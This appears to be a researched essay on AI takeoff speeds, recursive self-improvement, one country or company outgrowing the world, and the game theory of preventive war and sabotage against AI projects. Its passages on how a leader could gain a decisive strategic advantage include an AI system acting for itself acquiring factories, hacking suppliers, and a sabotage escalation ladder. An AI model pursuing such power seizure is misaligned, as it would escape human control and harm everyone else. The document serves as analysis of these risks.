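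"Twice as capable" also needs a definition. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrates the problem with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One common measure of players is a strength score, where the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds that one beats the other. A player with twice the strength wins two games out of three (ignoring draws), one with 16 times the strength wins 16 out of 17, and one with 130,000 times the strength practically never loses. Chess ratings are the logarithm of this score, so these advantages are about 120, 480 and 2,050 rating points. Exponential growth in strength is therefore linear growth in rating, and there is no agreement on which kind of scale suits general intelligence.

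Extra capability also does not bring a proportional advantage over an opponent. Takahashi argues that many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they get larger, so the benefits of more computing power grow slowly. If looking one move further ahead takes ten times the work, an actor with 16 times the computing power can see about one move further, and one with 130,000 times can see about five. He concludes that only overwhelming superiority in prediction is decisive. On this view, a four-month lead would matter little if AI progress continued at about today's pace, but a great deal if it were much faster.

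### Local or distributed takeoff

The formula takes the lead time as given, but people disagree about whether one project could keep its gains to itself for that long. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", debated this on a blog in 2008.

Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, in which an AI that could redesign itself would use each gain to find the next. The gains would accumulate inside one project, perhaps a small one, before outsiders could react. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that came to dominate all the others. Hanson expected many projects to advance together. He thought that most progress comes from many small innovations by many people, and that a capable AI would need more accumulated knowledge than one team could produce alone,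 so projects would trade with and copy one another. He pointed to farming and industry, each of which made the world economy grow much faster without putting one farm or firm in charge of it.

AI has since developed more as Hanson expected. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power behind notable AI models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Much of the progress has thus come from buying more chips, which several rich companies can do and a small secret team cannot. But the loop Yudkowsky describes could also begin inside a large company that already owns the chips, and most potential rivals would then lack the money to compete.

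### Gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that there will be a sudden jump. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he argues that before anyone builds an AI that could transform the world overnight, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms it a little more slowly. More precisely, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, which would still be extraordinary. But on this view, the first superintelligence would arrive when other companies and armies already used systems nearly as good.

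Wu gives several reasons why a takeoff might not produce a single winner. If the takeoff isn't short, a competitor may make a breakthrough of its own. Some competitors may be working in secret, so the leader cannot disable them. The leader may hit diminishing returns, and the others may then catch up. Even a sufficient lead has to last long enough for the leader to use it, while its victim looks for ways to resist.

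These objections show that a single AI is not bound to win, but Bostrom considers a singleton only more likely than not. The objections are also weaker when progress is faster, because a competitor with a week to respond is much worse off than one with five years.

A decisive lead may not require a sudden takeoff, however. In a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that faster progress makes any given lead worth more, even if the acceleration is smooth and shared by everyone. If all developers worked ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal forty months of progress at the old pace. If capability doubled every four months at the old pace, the leader would go from being twice as capable as its rivals to about 1,000 times as capable. Christiano's gradual takeoff is therefore compatible with one winner. A gradual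 takeoff would give everyone more warning, but that helps only if they use the time to catch up or agree on rules.

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala questions whether an AI would need a decisive advantage to be dangerous. He proposes a lower threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe for human society but not necessarily to rule it. An actor with only a major advantage could therefore do terrible harm without ending anarchy. Sotala also describes ways AI could gain power slowly, for instance because people hand over more and more decisions to it.

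### How fast the loop could run

A short lead becomes overwhelming in the right-hand column of the table, where capability doubles every week. Ord's analysis gives reasons to doubt that this pace could last. AI improves in steps, because people or AIs have to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next. He calls the time each step takes the generation time. If a generation takes eight weeks, weekly doubling requires every new system to be 256 times as capable as the one before it. Shorter generations would be a more plausible route to weekly doubling.

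Many economic models of self-improvement predict that capability would become infinite by some finite date if the feedback were strong enough. Their designers don't believe this literally, but it encourages the idea that a takeoff would be almost instantaneous. Ord proves that capability can't become infinite in a finite time if the generation time has a minimum, however much each generation gains. Infinitely many generations would have to fit into a finite period, as they would if each took half as long as the last. Training runs and experiments probably can't keep getting shorter like that.

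Ord considers a different sequence plausible. Progress would start at the pace of human research, speed up as automation shortened each generation, run for a while at a much faster but steady rate, and then level off. A lead would be worth most during the fast, steady stretch and would shrink near the end if the follower were heading for the same plateau. But Ord notes that an intelligence explosion might stall because of limits in the AI that started it, so two projects might level off at different capabilities.

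Ord expects that, even without runaway growth, self-improvement will widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and so make a winner-take-all contest more likely.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They study a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the strengths of these three links is greater than one.

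The test can be applied to a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, which halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Such a doubling is estimated to raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so research effort has to double whenever efficiency does for efficiency to keep growing at the same pace. AI could double research effort by itself if each point on the index raised that effort by about 15 per cent.

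The actual figure seems to be lower. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain comes to 9 per cent a point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would increase research effort by about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same method would give 2 to 4 per cent a point.

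The threshold is also uncertain. It depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain for the whole development process, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below 9. Faster recent growth in research inputs would raise it again. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, but no developer publishes what fraction of its research spending this represents. The calculation is therefore good evidence that the loop has not been overwhelmingly strong, but weak evidence about which side of the threshold it is on now.

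A loop that passed the test could still stall. If training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power and AI improves only one of them, it can cut the total by half at most. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also list possible bottlenecks, including computing power for experiments, which used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs, so a leader in ideas might have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

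Ord shows that measuring the return to capability over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the return may change later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models improvements as spreading through successive generations of AI much as infections spread through a population. If each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, progress amplifies itself. In the model, this can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can also be fast without it. A rival watching the leader's published results could therefore miss the moment when the lead began to grow.

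### What the developers measure

Developers' own figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work and at least collaborates with people on over 90 per cent. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

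According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for running finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to the work.

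None of this shows by itself how much faster AI is improving. If agents take over half the tasks but people still have to do the slowest ones, overall progress may barely speed up. Tadepalli (2026) adds in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that companies report different statistics and that researchers have no common measure for comparing them.

In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its AI had sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published a report in November, which Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use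 of its own AI. More computing power did not explain the speed-up, and new staff or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain how long it lasted.

The two findings are closer than they appear. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, slightly short of a doubling. METR's range also extends well above and below a doubling.

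Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the estimate understates AI's effect on research itself. AI speeds up thinking and coding but doesn't supply more chips, and the easiest ideas run out first, so that work must have sped up much more than twofold to double the overall pace. Linch is right about the direction of the error, but the same reasoning suggests that shortening the doubling time further may take a lot of AI labour.

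There are reasons for caution about the METR estimate. Anthropic commissioned the study and removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing from the published version, saying it might help competitors. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. But METR has been willing to criticise the company. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report's staff survey was small and badly framed.

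Another problem is that much of the published evidence consists of test scores. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) warns that a better score shows that the resulting system improved, but not how the process that improved it behaves. It mentions an experiment in which a model trained against its own judgements accepted more and more of its answers, while the share that were correct stayed the same.

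If METR's central estimate is right, a four-month lead now gives the leader the same advantage as an eight-month lead did a year earlier. Starting from a four-month doubling time, that advantage grows from 2 times to 4, or to between about 2.5 and 8 times across METR's range. This is a real change, but far smaller than the factors of thousands that a fast takeoff would produce. The speedup is also not unique to one company if rivals are speeding up similarly, as OpenAI's figures suggest. However, the tests included three internal models better than any that Anthropic had released, so rivals may not know how far behind they are.

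The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) at the end of November 2026 makes no firm prediction about what comes next. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and progress could slow down or speed up.

### From capability to usable power

An AI that can design a weapon doesn't yet have one. Wu gives the example of nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in 1938, more than six years before the first atomic bomb exploded. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports similar doubts among international relations scholars. Some stress that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement, production and training. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent, and that even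 a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

Slow factories do not by themselves cancel a short lead, because they delay both sides. If the leader and the follower each need two years to build a weapon, the leader still gets it first and has it alone for as long as its original lead.

A defence may be quicker to build than the attack it stops, which would shorten the leader's opportunity. Wu makes this point, noting that competitors need only enough capability to resist, not to rule. Suppose the leader needs *B* months to build its weapon, and the follower, which reaches the same capability *L* months later, needs *C* months to build a defence. The leader can then use the weapon without opposition for *L* + *C* − *B* months. If the lead is four months and the weapon takes 24 months to build, the leader has four months when the defence also takes 24 months, and one month when it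 takes 21. A defence that takes 18 months is ready two months before the weapon.

The leader also has to defeat its rivals within that time. A month might be enough to disable computers around the world, but Qin needed nine years to conquer its last six rivals. The follower has to know which defence to build, so if the leader kept its weapon secret, the follower would start preparing late and the leader would have more time to act.

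Physical work limits how much AI can speed this up. Takahashi observes that an AI seeking better hardware would have to test new physical effects in experiments, which take as long as the processes under study. Detailed simulations of new physics are usually slower than the processes themselves. In his view, a leader would need either to control most of the world's computing power or to keep rebuilding its own hardware faster than others could. But he allows that an accidental lead could become permanent if the leader made it decisive before others caught up.

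Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in tasks where a computer can check the result, such as software, mathematics and games, and progress to be slower in messier fields. A developer could therefore be years ahead in writing code but no better than its rivals at producing drones or missiles. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because the weapon is mostly code. A lead in capability would first become usable power through these attacks, which could target the electricity grids and chip factories that rivals need to catch up.

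## Economic models of one country outgrowing the rest

A country that led in AI might come to dominate the world if its economy grew until everyone else's was tiny in comparison. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that such growth could give a country a decisive strategic advantage without aggression or any breach of international norms. The article was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, and Davidson calls it speculative and its conclusions lightly held. At the policy institute RAND, Sytsma also models how a temporary lead in AI could turn into economic dominance, in *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

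### Why the larger economy pulls away

For about a century, rich economies have grown roughly exponentially, which means their growth rate does not depend on their size. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 3 per cent a year, the American economy will still be eight times as large a hundred years later.

Countries' shares of world output change when larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. At present a country can spend its output on more machines, but it can't buy more workers in the same way. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could also spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output.

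Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when this loop speeds up. Doubling all the workers and machines roughly doubles production. The larger economy can also pay for more research, and every factory can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles. In their model, growth accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1. Here λ/φ is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 per cent, and β is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines and AI workers rises by 1 per cent. They use a US estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ, so β must exceed 0.68. If doubling every input exactly doubles production, β is 1 and the condition holds easily.

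Davidson uses a simple equation for growth of this kind:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

In the equation, Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate equals k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.05, time is in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's yearly growth rate at that moment | Leader's share |
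|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 10% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 20% | 75% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 100% | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 1,000% | 99% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 10. No real economy can produce that, so the formula is a guide only until some physical limit slows growth.

The follower takes the same path as the leader, ten years behind, so it reaches the leader's starting output of 2 in year 10. The delay stays the same, but it produces a larger gap in output as growth speeds up, just as a developer's lead of a few months matters more when AI progress accelerates. Davidson gives an example closer to real economies. At today's 3 per cent growth, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If output came to double every two years, those 14 years would be seven doublings, and the leader would produce 128 times as much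 as the follower.

Fast growth lets one country keep outgrowing the rest only if the growth rate also depends on size. Erdil and Besiroglu show that AI could push growth above 30 per cent a year even without increasing returns. They estimate that the hardware to replace one worker would cost about $15,000 if software matched the efficiency of the human brain, and at that price an economy would have to invest about a fifth of its output to grow that fast. But in their model the growth rate settles at a level that does not depend on size, so two countries that invested at the same rate would keep their shares of world output. A head start would still raise a country's share. If the United States grew at 30 per cent for five years while everyone else stayed at 3 per cent, its share would rise from 25 to about 52 per cent, and would stop rising once the others grew as fast.

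### Trade and foreign suppliers

The two-country example treats each economy as if it made everything it used. Since countries trade, the unit that grows is a group of trading partners. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, cut itself off, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It could then insist on trade deals that preserved its lead, because it would still grow faster than the others if it refused to trade. A smaller country or bloc couldn't credibly threaten to stop trading, because its own share of world output would shrink.

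Davidson thinks it plausible that a country leading in AI could produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900, and if AI multiplied American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce over 70 per cent. The same increase would give China two-thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries and never came near half.

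A bloc can start with a larger share of world output than any single country. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent. But a majority this narrow would take a long time to matter. Under his equation, with the rest of the world united against it, the bloc would have to grow a hundredfold to reach a three-quarters share, whereas the leader in the table only had to double. While the majority stayed this narrow, Canada's departure alone would give it to the other side.

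No country makes everything it needs, either. Chip production depends on specialised steps in many countries, including the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, which an isolated United States would have to reinvent. Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be costly, but he imagines it might cut everyone's output to a third and still leave the leader's share above half. The leader could also loosen its ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to get favourable terms. If its output were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover its losses.

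This reply assumes that a break would damage both sides equally. Suppose a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of it in a break, while the others lost half of theirs. Each side would then have 20 per cent of the original world output, and the leader would no longer have a majority. A country that specialised in AI and bought its chips, minerals and machinery abroad could easily lose more than the others.

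### Copying

Davidson considers copying the most serious objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, but followers can imitate it, which is how Japan, South Korea and China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI developers copy each other too. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model with training techniques that American companies had developed. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and it made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its answers, and rivals can reverse-engineer robots and chips sold abroad.

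To prevent this, a leading country would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, even though the sales make its citizens richer. Davidson points out that a sale benefits both the seller and the buyer but also teaches the buyer's country something about the technology, and neither company has any reason to treat that as a drawback.

He also expects the new technology to spread to factories abroad. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside any one country. An American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for such contracts, the German firms might keep most of the gains. More would go to Americans if one American company had a monopoly, or if American owners gradually bought up the foreign factories.

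Copying is not automatic, however. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), Britain's output per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* similarly argues that countries without a leading AI developer of their own face the greatest economic and security risks from AI. A leader might need to block only the few rivals able to copy quickly.

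### The argument over how fast followers can copy

Kokotajlo disputed Davidson's view of copying in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He argued that people copy at human speed. If AI made one country progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop, because no human employees would know the secrets. Kokotajlo had argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage. He has since called a key argument of that post flawed and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

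Davidson answered that faster growth would speed up copying too. Goods would travel and spread faster, and an AI that copies starts with more clues than one that invents. The two were imagining different followers. Davidson had in mind a China six months behind the United States, with other countries using AI from both. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lag would be too much. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, the AI of a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers when the leader's AI is already speeding up algorithmic progress a hundredfold.

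Davidson then estimated that a six-month lead in such a scenario might equal having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He conceded that copying might well be too slow against that advantage. But he expected software progress to level off eventually, leaving followers with AI about as good as the leader's. If factories still needed years to expand at that point, the followers could catch up. Kokotajlo expected the growth of software and of industry to overlap, so that the leader would already own most of the useful factories by the time others had comparable AI.

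The dispute is therefore about whether factories can multiply within months. Kokotajlo even suggested that Israel could outgrow the world from a six-month lead, then noticed that the United States, with more than ten times the computing power in his example, would probably catch up. Any small country in the lead would have the same difficulty with rivals that have more computing power.

### Why a seizure of power would make blocking easier

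Davidson thinks the leading country would need a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. Democratic governments would struggle to do that because companies would lobby against losing foreign sales, voters would lose income, and many people would object to impoverishing friendly democracies for the sake of dominance. Current American policy also favors exporting technology. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, describes a plan to establish American dominance through technology exports.

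A small group that took over the government in a coup would have fewer of these problems. It would probably want power for its own sake, so it would care more about its share of the world's output than about how rich the country was. It would also need fewer willing helpers. An export ban normally depends on officials to enforce it and managers to obey it, and either may refuse or cheat. If obedient AIs ran the government and much of the economy, the group could block the sales it disliked.

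That removes political resistance but not the other obstacles. Foreigners could still study whatever the country had already sold, and a coup might drive away suppliers the country still needed. Davidson thinks an American-led bloc against authoritarian states is the more likely route, since export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher William MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian governments might lose the race to advanced AI but win the industrial race that followed.

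### Whether the winners would stay together

If 51 people out of 100, each with an equal share of the economy, can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. This is an economic version of the problem Bostrom's conspirators face.

Davidson gives four reasons why the rule might not hold. Some groups take the risk anyway, as coup plotters do. The members might use AI to bind themselves never to split. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller faction could claim against the rest. If the winner is one country, its government can stop 51 per cent of the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two most convincing.

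One commenter raised a problem with the point about government by asking where a government would get the power to restrain its richest citizens once most people were poor and their labour unnecessary. If that power came from an army of obedient AIs, the outcome would depend on who gave the AIs their orders.

### Resources in space

A country could also take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might expand its output enormously.

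Whether space resources would make a leading country dominant depends on how they are divided. If every country claimed them in proportion to its output, a country with 60 per cent of the world economy would get 60 per cent of space, leaving its share unchanged. Its share would rise only if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, perhaps because rivals could not get there in time or believed its promises to leave them alone. Davidson does not settle whether this would happen.

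Claiming a share of the solar system in proportion to output can still preserve a country's earlier lead. If the two countries in the table both have a maximum output of 20, the leader reaches it in year 9, when it has 92 per cent of their combined output. The follower reaches it in year 19, and they are equal. But if the leader claims 92 per cent of the solar system in year 9, the follower will never have the resources to draw level, however good its technology becomes. The claim would last only as long as the leader could defend it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also bars states from appropriating the Moon and other celestial bodies, so this route fits poorly with a rise that breaks no norms.

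### Whether one company could do it

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and calls this unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would have to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI, for example by automating its research first and then buying most of the world's computing power. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its competitors. Since AI would by then do nearly all mental work, the company would control almost all of that work worldwide.

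The company would still need factories, power stations and machines. Davidson puts the world's stock of these at about $400 trillion. He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of them and has nine months left before a rival catches up in AI. To match the world's stock in that time, it would have to double its own every month, since nine doublings multiply it by 512.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains how to compute such a rate from government tables of what each industry buys from the others. At that pace, the company's $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world did not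 grow.

Commenters argued to Davidson that current production methods are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could design. He agreed that the calculation should start after the burst of software progress, when the company would have much better AI and would have had more time for experiments with robots. In his revised case, the company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of equipment, with a doubling time that starts at a month and keeps shortening. The equipment would have to double every 17 days on average to pass $400 trillion in six months, and Davidson still bet against that happening.

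The deadline matters because people learn to make things better by making them. If rivals had equally good AI and more factories, their next doubling would give them more experience than the company had ever had, and they would improve faster from then on. Davidson later acknowledged that a smarter AI might learn more from each machine it built.

A company would be easier to direct than a country, so it could refuse deals that helped others to copy it. But it would need the cooperation of firms like ASML, which could demand a large part of the profits or wait six months and sell to the next developer. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligence could overcome this dependence on ASML by hacking it, buying it or hiring away its staff. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because much of what such firms know is in people's heads or on machines with no internet connection. Governments could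 tax factories on their soil, and the company's own government would have strong security reasons to step in.

The same reasoning would apply to an AI system that acted for itself. It would pay no wages, and if its copies shared one goal, none would be tempted to split off. But it would start with no property, and if it came to own factories in other people's countries, it would depend on their governments until it could defend the factories itself.

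### Economists' doubts

All of this assumes that growth will accelerate, which most economists do not expect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews their reasons. Daron Acemoglu estimates only modest gains over ten years. Philippe Aghion and colleagues accept that AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas, but find that sectors that are hard to improve hold growth back. Charles Jones calls such sectors and tasks weak links. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people still had to do the other tenth at the old speed, output could rise at most tenfold. After that, more AI workers would add nothing, and a large country would have no growth advantage over a small one.

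In a 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues reply with a model of a network of innovations in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two sides thus disagree less about the mathematics than about whether, and how soon, AI will take over the last, hardest tasks.

Forecasts reflect the same disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress by 2030. Even in that scenario, they expected American growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, compared with 2.4 per cent in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Disagreement about how capable AI will become explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. If the United States grew at 3.5 per cent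 a year for 25 years and the rest of the world at 2.4 per cent, the American share of world output would rise from 25 to about 30 per cent.

The economists were judging a world in which AI surpasses people at many tasks, whereas Davidson's equation assumes that AI does practically all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu add that many objections to explosive growth are not quantified, so it is hard to tell whether a bottleneck would stop growth at 4 per cent or at 40. They think there is about an even chance that this century will bring widespread automation followed by growth above 30 per cent a year, but they warn against confidence in that estimate. No economy has ever grown like this, so neither side can test its view against a close precedent.

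### Armed reaction

Davidson deliberately leaves out military force, both the leader's and everyone else's. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told him that this omission undermines the claim that growth alone could bring a decisive advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither, because both have nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to resist depended heavily on the size of its economy, but this is no longer true for a state whose nuclear force can survive a first strike.

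Davidson admitted the oversight and replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological one, which would probably let the leader disable its rivals' nuclear forces at some point. The podcast page suggests that an economy twice the size of its rival's might be 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. That could be true only where the extra size came from better technology, since the American economy was more than twice as large as Japan's in 2002 without being 30 years ahead. Kokotajlo argues more directly that six months at a hundred times the normal pace would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and he thinks a small country with weapons 50 years ahead could defeat a large one.

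Even with 99 per cent of the world's output, the leader would be an extreme case of unipolarity rather than a singleton until it had such weapons.

The leading country's rivals would also see its lead growing, because economic output is harder to hide than an AI model. In the two-country example, the leader's share rises by only eight percentage points in the first five years and by 24 in the next five. A rival that feared those later gains could turn to sabotage or preventive war in the first five years, while the two economies were still of similar strength.

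## Game theory of sabotage, deterrence and merger

A rival that sees a leader pulling away has a reason to attack while it can still win. But war costs both sides something, so there should always be some division of the stakes that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to agree on one. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that they have reason to hide or exaggerate, and they may be unable to bind themselves to a deal that they will later want to break.

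### A promise the leader cannot make

Suppose countries A and B divide a prize worth 100 a year, such as influence over the rest of the world. B holds half the prize and would have an even chance of winning a war today. A's AI is improving so quickly that by next year B would have only a one-in-ten chance of winning. The winner of a war would take the whole prize from then on, but each side would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting.

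If B fights now, it can expect 50 minus 10, or 40 a year. If it waits, it can expect 10 minus 10, or nothing, from a war next year, so A could then demand the whole prize and B would gain nothing by resisting. A also expects only 40 from fighting now, so both would be better off if A kept 55 a year and gave B 45 for ever. But next year A could expect 80 from a war, and no authority would hold it to a promise to keep giving B 45. B foresees this and attacks now. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

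Paying B in advance doesn't solve it. Even if A handed over the entire prize this year, B would get 100 once instead of 40 every year. In Fearon's model, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning a war this year and next, δ is the value B puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain today, and C is B's cost of war, measured in years of the whole prize. If δ is 0.9, the entire future is worth ten years of the prize, so a war that costs B a tenth of the future has a C of 1. The left side is then 0.31 and the right side 0.01, so B attacks. With the same odds and a cost that is still a tenth of the future, B attacks at any δ above 0.6.

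A slower decline can be peaceful. If B's chance of winning fell by four percentage points a year for ten years, A could offer B enough to prevent war. Fighting now would be worth 400 to B, and fighting after a year's wait would be worth 324, so B would wait if it received 76 of this year's 100. It would need slightly less each year after that. B would attack only if its chance of winning fell by about seven points a year or more. *War as a Commitment Problem* concludes more generally that large, rapid shifts in power can cause preventive wars, first strikes and wars over anything that affects future bargaining power.

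B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though neither side has misjudged the other and A may have no plans to invade. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait, which he says aimed to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the world's oil. Iraq was never going to invade the United States. By the same logic, a government might attack a foreign AI project that threatened nobody's territory.

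The commitment problem also undermines a plan that Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win the AI race, it should offer China a deal. China would accept limits on AI in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee of non-interference. But by then the United States would be in the position A reaches next year, and nothing would oblige a later president to keep the guarantee, so China would have reason to act before the offer came.

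The same difficulty arises when striking first improves the odds. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Suppose A and B would each win 65 per cent of the wars they started. Each could then expect 55 from attacking, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Cyberattacks, which work best by surprise, might create such an advantage. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, since the powers of 1914 believed in them but had lived at peace with the same weapons for years.

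Secrecy makes a deal harder still. Before their war in 1904, Japan could not convince Russia that its army was good. Russia had no reason to believe a bare claim, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan. An AI developer whose advantage was knowing of flaws in a rival's software would have the same problem, because the rival could fix them once it learned of them. The online post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's obstacles to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

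### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this readiness to attack as a deterrent. A state that races to superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and has its rivals at its mercy if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project either way, and a government that expects this has little reason to start. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

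Sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and find out what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or power plants.
4. Missiles hit the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In the example of A and B, sabotage gives B a cheaper option than war. If B could stop A from pulling ahead at a cost of 2, instead of the 10 that war would cost, B would keep almost all it had, and A would have gained nothing from the money it spent.

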